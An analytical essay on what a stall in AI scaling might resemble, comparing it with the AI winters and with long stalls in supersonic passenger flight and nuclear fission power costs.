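# Technologies That Stalled for Decades as a Guide to What Would Follow a Stall in AI Scaling

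## What a stall in AI scaling would be, and which past stalls it might resemble

Scaling in artificial intelligence (AI) means improving systems by training or running them with more computing power, data and money. A scaling stall would be a period when adding resources stopped producing clearly more capable systems, or when the resources stopped growing. Scaling has not yet stalled in either sense, so predictions of what would follow have to draw on other cases. The usual comparison is with the AI winters, two periods when funding and interest in AI collapsed and then recovered. Some other technologies stalled for far longer. Airlines flew passengers at supersonic speeds from the 1970s until 2003. Nuclear fission power works, but the cost of building it rose. Research on fusion energy advanced quickly until the 1990s and then had to wait for larger machines. After 1972, no astronaut travelled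 beyond low Earth orbit for decades. A stall in AI scaling might resemble the AI winters or these four longer stalls.

### Scaling and its diminishing returns

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns by predicting text. Engineers track its *test loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, plotted test loss separately against computing power (*compute*), the amount of training data and the size of the model, and it fell steadily in each plot. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* that the plots make the trend look better than it is. Both axes are logarithmic, so the steady fall is a power law with a small exponent, which means that even a large increase in compute, data or model size reduces the loss only slightly.

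The law is *E* = *k*/*C*^*a*, where *E* is the error, *C* is the compute, *a* is the exponent and *k* is a constant. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that each halving of the remaining error takes "a million times as much compute". A million is about 2^20, so *a* is about 1/20. Ten times the compute then leaves 89% of the error, a hundred times leaves 79%, and a million times leaves 50%.

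Users care about a model's abilities rather than its test loss, though, and those abilities have risen in steadier steps. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By that rule, increasing resources from 10 units to 100 improves a model as much as increasing them from 1 to 10. Altman has a commercial interest in this claim, and it is hard to test because it gives no unit of intelligence.

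The research organisation METR uses a more testable measure, the *time horizon*, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because training methods stay nearly the same within a family while compute varies. Over about four orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the time horizon by roughly the same factor. A single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation left after adjusting for the different starting levels of each model family and benchmark.

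Steady progress has therefore needed exponentially growing resources, and so far it has had them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped prepare, estimates that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, it grows roughly 3,000-fold in five years. Better algorithms have also cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. The report estimates that the largest training runs cost about $500 million in compute and that the next generation would cost $1 billion to $10 billion.

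### A stall in returns and a stall in resources

A stall in returns would mean that the scaling curve bends, so that another tenfold increase in compute brings little or no gain. Diminishing returns alone are not a stall, because a power law never goes flat and anyone who can keep multiplying compute can keep gaining. Whitfill and colleagues saw their line level off for the largest models. This seems to be partly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger versions had too little data for their size. When Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this, the common slope accounted for 95% of the variation. They still report some bending and do not call the evidence decisive.

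In a stall in resources, the scaling curve would hold, but nobody would pay for the compute needed to move further along it. Bengio and colleagues write that if investments of hundreds of billions of dollars fail to generate revenue, companies may cut back sharply, which would slow the fivefold annual growth in compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) likewise treats revenue from AI systems as a singularly important measure, since compute may not keep growing exponentially if there is a limit to what the extra compute earns. Scaling also depends on how much computation engineers can get from each dollar and each chip. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) treats repeated doublings of this efficiency as a condition of further scaling, and adds that there is no agreement yet on how often they occur.

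Whitfill and colleagues modeled how much a stall in resources would slow AI down. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, which improve as researchers spend compute on experiments. Compute therefore contributes twice, and the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving one halves the other. If compute stopped growing, the algorithms would still improve, but by ever smaller percentages, and the exponential trend would end. Under OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028, agents that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and agents that do so 80% of the time arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies.

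This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that compute, rather than human or AI researchers, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress accelerates on existing hardware. Someone who thinks that likely will expect a stall in resources to matter much less. The second is that the time horizon grows at a constant rate, doubling every seven months. "Time Horizon 1.1" (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Unless compute growth sped up to match, the time horizon does not grow in strict proportion to compute. Either way, the forecast dates are too late, though the direction of the effect still holds.

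A stall in resources may not be shorter than a stall that requires a new method, even though investors can change their minds faster than researchers can find one. Crewed flight beyond low Earth orbit stalled for decades after it lost its funding.

### The AI winters and the inference from them

The standard history has two AI winters. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) dates the first from the mid-1970s through 1980. Programs that reasoned by formal logic had failed to cope with real-world problems, as the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. The historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the US Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency that same year from funding work without a direct military use. The field recovered with expert systems, programs that applied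 rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. By 1985 investment in them was about $1 billion a year. The second winter lasted from the late 1980s to the early or mid-1990s. Expert systems had proved brittle and costly to maintain, the special workstations that ran them lost out to cheaper general-purpose machines, and at the end of 1987 the Pentagon's agency abandoned its flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle. Statistical methods that learned from data then revived the field. By these dates, the first winter lasted about six years and the second somewhat less than a decade.

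Forecasting from this history requires a *reference class*, which is the group of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out, and a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome occurred within that group.

1. AI scaling stalls.
2. The right reference class for the stall is the AI winters.
3. Both winters ended within about a decade, so the base rate of recovery in that time is two out of two.
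4. Progress in AI will therefore probably resume within about a decade.

Senator similarly uses the expert systems boom to ask what may follow the present one, but he allows for more than one ending. A boom may end in disillusionment, which produced the AI winters. It may also deflate slowly as people learn what the technology is good for, or it may prove justified.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, and two cases make a small class. Laplace's rule of succession, an old method for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With two recoveries in two cases, it gives the next stall a 3 in 4 chance of ending quickly. Adding supersonic flight, fission, fusion and crewed flight beyond low Earth orbit, none of which resumed progress within a decade, makes the record two recoveries in six cases and lowers the chance to 3 in 8. With those four cases alone,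 the chance is 1 in 6, and step 4 would have to be changed to "progress will probably not resume for decades". These figures illustrate how much the conclusion changes with the choice of class, and are not estimates of anything.

People who expect catastrophe from advanced AI mostly fear systems well beyond present ones, so they would see a ten-year stall as a delay that most people now alive would outlive. A forty-year stall would give safety researchers and governments far longer to prepare, and would weaken any argument for urgency that assumes such systems will arrive soon.

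Step 3 is also less secure than the standard history makes it look. Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that the 1970s were no winter at all, except at a few elite laboratories. Membership of the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) rose from 1,241 when Lighthill's report appeared in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978. He gives the second winter a much longer span, calling it "a two-decade slump" in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also in Communications of the ACM. He notes that the term "artificial intelligence" was still becoming rarer in print in 2010, and that no AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010. *Between the Booms*, his article in the same magazine, reports that attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. If Haigh is right,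 the class has only one member, which took about twenty-five years to get back to its peak.

Conference attendance and word counts measure interest, however, and the machines kept getting better. Speech recognition on home computers became usable by the end of the 1990s. Bell Labs' neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting the weights of many simple connections) went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996. Much of this work was called "machine learning" or "pattern recognition", among other names. The second winter was a long slump in the field's fortunes but hardly a halt in what computers could do, so the length of a stall depends on what one measures.

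### Three kinds of plateau

A *capability plateau* occurs when the best achieved performance stops rising. Bengio and colleagues describe a scenario of this kind, in which AI progress stalls by 2030, and compare it to the speed of passenger aircraft. In a *deployment plateau*, the technology works but its use shrinks or stops growing. Expert systems are a fair example. The computer maker DEC said that its expert systems saved it more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it had 59 technical staff maintaining them, which few other companies could afford. A *cost plateau* occurs when the cost of achieving a given result stops falling.

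Any of the three can occur without the others. Frontier AI models might stop improving while the price of using them fell and more firms adopted them, which would be a capability plateau and neither of the other two. The three can also cause one another. If the cost of computation stopped falling and budgets stopped growing, compute would stop growing too, and AI would be in the resource stall described above.

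Here, a *lasting* plateau is one of 25 years or more, whether or not it later ended. The cutoff is a convention, set well above the usual length given for the AI winters, and 20 or 30 years would be just as reasonable. The second AI winter lasted almost exactly 25 years by Haigh's conference figures, but far less by Senator's dates.

A plateau has *ended* if the technology has since clearly passed its earlier peak. Every other plateau is open. We don't classify any as permanent because nobody can observe permanence; someone who studied AI conferences in 1999 would have seen thirteen years of decline and no sign of the recovery to come. Leaving out open plateaus makes stalls look shorter than they are. If one stall ended after 10 years, another ended after 20, and a third is still open after 50, the two that ended average 15 years, but all three average almost 27 years so far, and that average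 will rise if the third continues. A guide based only on stalls that ended, such as the AI winters, has this bias.

### Learning rates

Cost plateaus need a separate measure, the *learning rate*, which is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles. At a learning rate of 20%, a unit that costs 100 will cost 80 after one doubling and 64 after two. The rate is negative when costs rise, so at minus 10% the cost goes from 100 to 110 and then to 121. After ten doublings, the unit costs about 11 at the first rate and about 259 at the second.

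Each doubling of cumulative production takes as many units as all the production before it, so a technology that sells a few dozen units goes through only a few doublings, whatever its learning rate, while one that sells millions goes through many. Low sales therefore keep costs high, which keeps sales low, and both deployment and cost can stay on a plateau for a long time. The problem is worse when the learning rate is negative, because building more units raises the price.

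### Cases chosen because they stalled

Supersonic flight, fission, fusion and crewed flight beyond low Earth orbit were chosen as precedents because they stalled. They can show how a technology comes to stall for decades and what keeps it stalled, but not how often this happens. Likewise, stalls chosen because they ended, such as those of electric cars, rocket launch costs and gene therapy, can show how stalls end but not how often they do. Estimating base rates would require a list of technologies compiled without regard to how they fared.

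## Supersonic passenger flight: reached in the 1970s, given up in 2003

Airliner cruising speeds doubled roughly every twelve years from about 1930 to 1958 and have hardly changed since. Around 1930 the Ford Trimotor, an early American airliner, cruised at about 90 knots (nautical miles per hour). The Douglas DC-3 reached about 180 knots in the mid-1930s, the large propeller aircraft of the late 1940s about 270, and the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, about 480. Long-haul jets now cruise at about 490. The exception was Concorde, an Anglo-French airliner that carried a small number of passengers at twice the speed of sound between 1976 and 2003.

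Concorde flew at about 1,160 knots, the speed the old trend would have given for 1973. A graph of top airliner speeds drawn in 1976 would have shown no stall. The trend had to end eventually, since by 2026 it would have reached speeds high enough to escape the Earth's gravity, but the graph did not show where it would end.

The air speed record has also stalled. An American SR-71 spy plane set it in July 1976, at about 3,530 km/h. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post on trends that level off, describes the record's history as a succession of three or four technologies, each improving until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The last was the ramjet, an engine that compresses air by its own forward speed, and the post argues that nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop a successor. The SR-71's engines were really turbojets that worked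 partly as ramjets at high speed, but this does not undermine the argument. The X-15, a rocket plane released in flight from a bomber, had already flown about twice as fast in 1967.

### Why flying faster than sound takes more fuel

In level flight, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag. The *lift-to-drag ratio* is therefore the weight an aircraft can hold up with each unit of thrust. A Boeing 747 has a ratio of about 17, so one tonne of thrust holds up 17 tonnes of aircraft.

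Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, which is about 573 knots in the cold air where jets cruise. An aircraft's *Mach number* is its speed divided by the local speed of sound. Air accelerates as it passes over a wing, so some of it is supersonic when the aircraft is at about Mach 0.8. That air then slows abruptly in a shock wave, which wastes energy as heat and can separate the airflow from the wing. Sweeping the wings back delays the problem to about Mach 0.85, or 490 knots, and airliners have stayed at about that speed.

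Above Mach 1, the whole aircraft continuously produces shock waves, which add drag. *Much to Do About Concorde*, a 1976 article in the Environmental Law Reporter, explains that to limit this drag, designers need a slim fuselage and a short, thin wing that gives little lift. Concorde's lift-to-drag ratio at Mach 2 was only about 7.

The fuel that an aircraft burns per mile is

*f* = *Wc* / (*V* × *L/D*),

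where *W* is its weight, *c* is the fuel its engines burn per hour for each unit of thrust, *V* is its speed and *L/D* is the lift-to-drag ratio. Speed is in the denominator because a faster aircraft spends less time in the air for each mile. Concorde flew about 2.4 times as fast as a 747, and its engines burned about twice as much fuel per hour for each unit of thrust, which left it about 20% ahead. Its lower lift-to-drag ratio then cost it a factor of about 2.4. Overall, each tonne of Concorde burned roughly twice as much fuel per mile as each tonne of 747, and Concorde also weighed more for each seat.

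Heat also limited Concorde to about Mach 2, because friction with the air warmed its skin and the aluminium alloy could withstand about 127 °C over the aircraft's life. Going much faster would have required building in titanium or steel.

The sonic boom comes from the same shock waves. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) that the shocks from different parts of the aircraft merge on the way down into two, one at the nose and one at the tail, and people on the ground hear a thunder-like crack. The boom follows the aircraft along its whole supersonic route, over a strip tens of miles wide. Concorde's boom raised the air pressure on the ground by about 2 pounds per square foot. In 1964 the FAA had military jets produce eight sonic booms a day over Oklahoma City for six months, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said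 they could not learn to live with them.

The FAA banned civil flight above Mach 1 over the United States in 1973. The agency said that it did not object to speed itself, but that researchers could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom.

### Concorde and its rivals

In November 1962, Britain and France signed a treaty to build Concorde. Cost estimates that year ranged from £70 million to £150 million. The British Treasury expected no financial return and warned that even the higher figure was probably too low. The project went ahead partly because Britain wanted to join the European Economic Community. At Britain's request, the treaty imposed heavy penalties for cancelling. By 1976 the programme had cost between £1.5 billion and £2.1 billion, which is three to nine times the 1962 estimates after adjusting for inflation, depending on which figures are compared.

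Concorde's manufacturers forecast a market for 350 aircraft. When the prototype first flew in 1969, 16 airlines held non-binding options on 74. The manufacturers built 20. Six were for development, and British Airways and Air France, both state-owned, took seven each. The development bill comes to more than £100 million for each of those 14, while one Concorde cost about £23 million in 1977.

Twelve of the 16 airlines cancelled between June 1972 and June 1973, before the oil embargo began that October. Pan Am and TWA both withdrew on 31 January 1973, before Concorde's Soviet rival, the Tupolev Tu-144, crashed at the Paris air show in June. The oil crisis and the crash are therefore poor explanations for the lost sales, though people often blame them. When they cancelled, the airlines already knew that the US might close its land routes, because the FAA had proposed its ban in 1970. They were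 also already flying the 747, which had entered service in 1970 and burned far less fuel per passenger than the 707.

The American competitor, the Boeing 2707, never flew. Boeing planned a titanium aircraft that would cruise at about Mach 2.7, but Congress ended federal funding in 1971, before the company had finished a prototype. The Tu-144 made only 55 passenger flights, from November 1977 to mid-1978, and Aeroflot withdrew it from passenger service after another crash.

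The United States nearly kept Concorde out of New York, which became its main route. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a State Department record, US transportation secretary William Coleman describes the objections to letting it land. It was noisier than expected, it used a lot of fuel, and an official study estimated that its damage to the ozone layer could cause 200 cases of skin cancer a year. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, doubted the skin cancer figure because military aircraft already made a great many supersonic flights. A Senate attempt to keep Concorde out had failed by two votes. In February 1976, Coleman allowed a trial of up to 16 months at New York and Washington, according to Hansard (1976), the record of the British Parliament. Service to New York did not begin until late 1977.

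On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde ran over a strip of metal on the runway at Paris. A tyre burst, rubber hit a fuel tank, and the aircraft caught fire and crashed, killing 113 people. Flights resumed in November 2001, during the slump in air travel that followed the September 11 attacks. Air France and British Airways retired their fleets in 2003, citing rising maintenance costs and low passenger numbers. The service had been unable to grow since 1979, when the manufacturers built the last Concorde.

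### Fuel and fares for a seat to New York

A return trip between London and New York is about 6,900 miles. With every seat full, Concorde flew 15.8 passenger-miles on a gallon of fuel and a 747 flew 46.4. The fuel for one passenger was therefore

- 6,900 / 15.8 ≈ 437 gallons on Concorde,
- 6,900 / 46.4 ≈ 149 gallons on a 747.

In 1997, when jet fuel cost about 60 cents a gallon, the fuel for each seat cost about $262 on Concorde and $89 on the 747. A return ticket on Concorde cost about $8,000, some thirty times the cheapest fare on the route (about $265). Fuel alone cost about as much per Concorde seat as an entire cheap ticket, so no saving elsewhere could have made Concorde a mass-market aircraft. But the extra fuel accounted for only about $170 of the $7,700 gap in fares. The rest came from the cost of crews and maintenance for a tiny fleet, and the prices that people in a hurry were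 willing to pay. A fairer comparison for those passengers is a first-class seat on a 747, which was also very expensive.

Estimates of the fuel penalty from the time vary. In Hansard (1973), the minister Cranley Onslow puts Concorde at 0.45 pounds of fuel per seat-mile and subsonic jets at 0.15 to 0.25 pounds, a ratio of 1.8 to 3. In LCV's *1976 Scorecard Vote* (1976), the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that wanted to keep Concorde out of American airports, gives three to four times the fuel of the largest jet. The calculation above gives 2.9, near the top of Onslow's range and just below the League's. Onslow also reported, a month into the oil embargo, that the manufacturers did not expect higher fuel prices to have a significant effect on sales.

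### Progress in everything except speed

Only speed plateaued, while aviation improved greatly in other ways. The 707 flew 33.3 passenger-miles on a gallon, the DC-10 of the early 1970s flew 53.6 at about the same speed, and the newest long-haul jets fly roughly twice as many as the 747. Airlines carried about 300 million passengers in 1970 and well over 4 billion in 2019. In the US, the average price of flying a mile, adjusted for inflation, has roughly halved since the late 1970s. Around 1970, about one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded, compared with about one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22.

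Airliner speed has therefore been on a capability plateau for almost seventy years, while the industry grew quickly. Supersonic service went through a deployment plateau and then disappeared. Both plateaus count as lasting under the 25-year convention, and neither has ended. Engineers kept working after 1960, but on engines with larger fans, lighter materials and safer systems, because airlines would pay for those.

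### Where the revival stands in December 2026

No airline flies passengers faster than sound, but three efforts might change that. The first is a change to US rules. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land by 3 December 2025 and to set final noise standards by June 2027 (National Law Review, *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, 2026). The FAA missed the first date and published a proposal on 2 July 2026 that would replace the speed limit with a noise limit. Operators could fly faster than sound over the US if they showed that the sonic boom raised air pressure at the surface by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, about an eighteenth of the increase from Concorde's boom.

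One way to meet that limit is *Mach cutoff*. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at cruising altitude, so a shock wave bends upwards as it descends. In still air, the shock wave never reaches the ground if the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound at ground level. That speed is about 340 metres per second, compared with 295 at cruising altitude, so the highest speed without a boom is about 340/295, or Mach 1.15. This is about a third faster than present airliners and much slower than Concorde.

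The proposal would not allow aircraft with a quieter boom that is still above the limit. The FAA says such designs need more research and notes that the UN's aviation body does not expect to have a noise standard for them until 2031. The FAA also does not expect any manufacturer to apply for certification without a second rule, which would cover takeoff and landing noise. Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) reports that the agency aims to finalise both rules by mid-2027. The House of Representatives passed a bill in March 2026 that would force the FAA to allow boomless flights, but the bill was still waiting in the Senate in July, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026).

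NASA is trying to make the boom quieter with the X-59, a research aircraft that will never carry passengers. Its nose takes up about a third of its length and spreads out the shock waves so that they do not merge. It first flew supersonically on 5 June 2026, according to NASA (2026), and reached its target of Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet a week later. By November it had flown more than 40 times and reached Mach 1.53, according to Antena 3's *Supersonicul „silențios” al NASA traversează pentru prima dată SUA* (2026). Its designers aim for a thump of about 75 decibels, roughly as loud as a closing car door, but nobody has confirmed that it is that quiet. dpa-AFX's *NASA's Quiet Supersonic Plane Builds Momentum Through 25th Flight* notes that the chase plane's booms had masked the X-59's sound on every flight up to then. NASA plans to measure the noise on the ground next, then fly over communities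 and ask people what they think of it.

Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company, wants to sell a supersonic airliner called Overture. Its small XB-1 demonstrator broke the sound barrier in January 2025, and on 10 February it used Mach cutoff to keep its sonic boom from reaching the ground. New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026) gives the company's plans for Overture: 60 to 80 passengers, a speed of Mach 1.7, and fares similar to business class. Boom has 130 orders and pre-orders from United, American and Japan Airlines. That is more than the 74 options Concorde had in 1969, but pre-orders can be as easy to drop as options were.

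The engine has been the harder part. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022, and GE, Safran and Pratt & Whitney all declined to replace it, so Boom decided to build its own. It first ran the engine's core on 21 November 2026, in a deliberately short test that its founder, Blake Scholl, had given less than even odds of working. The same core is to power gas turbines for AI data centres, which Boom hopes will pay for the airliner, although the first customer's $1.25 billion order for 29 of them fell through in September. Boom has been aiming to carry passengers in 2029, but United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said in October that this would not happen (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026).

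### Physics, economics and regulation

*Much to Do About Concorde* attributes the trouble mainly to physics, because aircraft face severe drag at supersonic speeds. That drag is as high now as it was in 1976. But it only makes supersonic flight expensive, and an expensive technology can still spread if people want it enough. Military aircraft, for example, have continued to fly at supersonic speeds.

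Airlines dropped Concorde when they could have had it, which supports the economic explanation, and the British Treasury had expected in 1962 that it would be uneconomic. Part of the reason is that each increase in speed saves less time than the one before. A flight of 3,000 nautical miles takes about 33 hours at 90 knots, 17 hours at 180, 6 hours at 490 and 2.6 hours on Concorde. The DC-3 doubled speed and saved about 17 hours, while Concorde more than doubled the speed of a jet and saved 3.5. The cost of flying faster had also jumped. The committee that first recommended a British supersonic airliner had assumed that a fast aircraft could make up for its fuel by flying more trips a day. That was true only while fuel was a small part of the cost of flying, and the 747 undercut Concorde even before the oil price rose.

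Trump's executive order attributes the stall to federal rules, which it describes as barriers that hinder supersonic technology. There is some good evidence for this explanation. The ban closed every route across the US, and for decades manufacturers could not tell what takeoff noise limit a new supersonic airliner would have to meet. The FAA proposed a standard in 1990 and withdrew it in 1994, then proposed another in 2020 and set it aside for international negotiations.

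But supersonic flight over the ocean stayed legal. London to New York was one of the richest routes in the world, and British Airways and Air France had no supersonic competition on it, yet no company has built a successor in the 47 years since the last Concorde left the factory. The manufacturers designed an improved Concorde with longer range and quieter engines, but abandoned it because of poor sales and rising fuel prices. People who blame regulation can reply that ocean routes alone were too small a market to pay for a new aircraft, and that land routes would have made it large enough. This may be right, but it means the market was marginal to begin with. They also have to explain why four established engine makers turned Boom down when the market Boom hoped for included flights over land.

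Physics made supersonic seats expensive, too few passengers would pay for the time saved, and the ban on overland flight shrank the market further. Governments can remove only the last of these obstacles by changing the law. If the FAA finishes its rules in 2027, that will allow a fairly clean test of the regulatory explanation. If the explanation is right, established manufacturers should then start supersonic projects of their own.

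## Nuclear fission power: a working technology whose costs rose

Unlike supersonic airliners, nuclear power stations are still in use, and they run in 31 countries. A fission reactor splits uranium atoms and uses the heat to make steam, which drives a turbine. Reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2025, according to *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026), a press release from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. But output has hardly grown for twenty years, and nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has halved since the mid-1990s. In most countries that built many reactors, later ones cost more than earlier ones. Uranium is cheap compared with the plant, so the price of nuclear electricity depends largely on the cost of construction.

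### The boom and the turn of the 1970s

In 1963 a New Jersey utility ordered a reactor from General Electric at a fixed price low enough to compete with coal. General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen of these "turnkey" plants at a loss to create a market. American utilities ordered about 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967, before anyone had run such large reactors for long. Orders peaked at 41 in 1973.

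Forecasts rose along with reactor orders. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity by 2000, or roughly 1,000 large reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency forecast 3,600 to 5,000 GW for the world. In 2000 the United States had about 97 GW and the world about 350 GW.

The forecasters had assumed that demand for electricity would keep growing at about 7% a year, which doubles it every decade. After the oil shock of 1973, demand in the United States grew less than half as fast, and utilities no longer needed the plants they had ordered. They ordered only four reactors in 1975 and none after 1978, and eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. French planners also overestimated demand. Grubler (2009), in *An assessment of the costs of the French nuclear PWR program 1970–2000*, notes that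 a government commission forecast in 1973 that demand would be 750 TWh in 2000, but it was only 430 TWh.

Worldwide, reactor construction starts peaked at 44 in 1976. The number of reactors under construction peaked at 234 in the late 1970s and was 73 by mid-2026, 36 of them outside China, according to Hangül's *Elektrikte yenilenebilir üretim küreselde nükleeri geçti*, an article on the *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2026*. Reactors take years to build and then run for decades, so nuclear power's share of electricity kept rising long after construction starts had peaked. It peaked at 17.5% in 1996 and fell to 8.8% in 2025, according to Green's *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (2026). Green campaigns against nuclear power, but the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, gives nearly the same figures in *Global highlights for 2025*, about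 17% in the mid-1990s and 9% now. Nuclear output grew by roughly a fifth over those years, while total world electricity generation more than doubled.

### Construction time and interest

Engineers usually quote a reactor's *overnight cost*, which is what it would cost if a company could build it in one night and pay no interest. The buyer also pays interest from the first concrete until the plant sells electricity. If a reactor has an overnight cost of 100, spent evenly over construction, and the interest rate is 8%, the total is about 127 if construction takes six years and about 164 if it takes twelve. The delay adds almost 30% even if the builder uses no more labour or materials.

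American utilities fared worse because interest rates were high in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Interest made up about 35% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% for those begun in the mid-1970s, according to *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020). At those shares, $100 of overnight cost becomes a total cost of $154 for the earlier plants and $286 for the later ones.

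### What rose inside an American plant

Overnight costs rose too. Eash-Gates and colleagues collected them for 107 American plants and fitted the standard curve

*C* ∝ *x*^(−*b*),

where *C* is the cost per unit of capacity and *x* is the cumulative capacity built. The learning rate, the percentage fall in cost per doubling, is then 1 − 2^(−*b*). They estimated it at minus 115%. Setting 1 − 2^(−*b*) equal to −1.15 gives 2^(−*b*) = 2.15, so each doubling of capacity multiplied the cost by 2.15. Industry guidelines assume that costs fall by about 6% per doubling. Starting from $1,000 per kilowatt, the two rates give:

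| Doublings of cumulative capacity | At −115% | At +6% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $2,150 | $940 |
| 2 | $4,620 | $884 |
| 3 | $9,940 | $831 |

After three doublings, the actual trend is twelve times the guideline. Any savings from experience were too small to offset the other changes that raised costs. This does not mean that building reactors made people worse at building them, because rules, wages and designs changed over the same years in which cumulative capacity grew.

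An average over many designs might hide savings within each one, so Eash-Gates and colleagues looked separately at the four standard designs of which the US had built more than 8 GW, the capacity at which savings should appear according to the guidelines. Costs rose in all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. But plants with the same reactor design differed in other ways, so utilities never really built the same plant twice.

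Eash-Gates and colleagues compared the cost of a common type of Westinghouse plant in 1976 and 1987 across 61 categories. Indirect costs accounted for 72% of the increase. These cover engineering offices, supervisors, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, not the concrete, steel and labour that go into the plant itself. A 1988 account from the US Department of Energy's cost database attributes the increase to new safety rules that came faster than designers could absorb them, workers having to redo finished work, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale.

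Labour productivity fell as well. Between 1976 and 1987, the steel that workers installed per hour on the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor, fell by 40%, and the concrete by 50%. Productivity in American construction as a whole fell by about 14% over the study period. In one survey of six sites, skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours. They attributed 27% of that lost time to missing materials and tools, a problem that has little to do with safety rules.

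Eash-Gates and colleagues link about a third of the increase in the containment's direct cost between 1976 and 2017 to prescriptive safety requirements. The containment's direct costs were only 3 to 4% of the whole plant's in 1976 and 1987, so safety requirements could account for a quite different share of the increase for an entire reactor. Most of the containment's increase came after 1987, when Westinghouse adopted a design that cools itself without pumps in an emergency and needs a steel shell five times as thick. Workers on the two American projects that used the design, Vogtle in Georgia and VC Summer in South Carolina, also installed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assume. The owners of VC Summer abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Vogtle's two reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than $30 billion, compared with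 the $14 billion their owners had expected.

### France built quickly and still paid more

In the United States, dozens of utilities ordered reactors from several manufacturers and built them under rules that kept changing. France had one state-owned utility, EDF, one reactor manufacturer, and one type of reactor, licensed from Westinghouse. Its government wanted the programme to succeed, and protesters and courts hardly slowed it. Between 1971 and 1999 France built 58 of these reactors, and by 2000 they supplied close to 80% of its electricity. They took an average of 76 months to build, compared with 108 months for a large American sample.

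EDF's success depended on restraint. Marcel Boiteux, who ran the company, recalled telling engineers with clever improvements to save them for the next series, because "right now, we change nothing". Later series changed a great deal, as Grubler's figures show:

| Series | Built | Reactors | Size (MW) | Average construction time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 1971–79 | 6 | 900 | 63 |
| CP1 | 1974–85 | 18 | 900 | 65 |
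| CP2 | 1976–87 | 10 | 900 | 67 |
| P4 | 1977–86 | 8 | 1,300 | 78 |
| P'4 | 1979–93 | 12 | 1,300 | 90 |
| N4 | 1984–99 | 4 | 1,500 | 126 |

France published no costs for individual reactors, so Grubler estimated the cost per kilowatt from EDF's total construction spending each year, given in a government report of 2000. He spread each reactor's spending over its construction period and divided the annual totals by the capacity under construction. In constant 1998 francs, the cost per kilowatt rose by a factor of about 3.5, from about 4,200 in 1974 to 7,000 in 1984, 10,000 in 1990 and 14,500 for the last four reactors. Across 24 combinations of data and assumptions, some of them deliberately implausible, it rose by a factor of 3 to 4.2. Operating costs stayed flat.

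France's learning rate depends on where the count of capacity doublings begins. If it begins with the first series, about 5.4 GW, capacity doubled about 3.5 times before the programme ended at 63 GW, and costs rose by about 42% per doubling. If it begins with the first reactor, capacity doubled about six times and costs rose by about 22% per doubling. Both increases are far smaller than the American one. Grubler warns against fitting one curve to the whole programme, because costs began to rise much faster after 1983.

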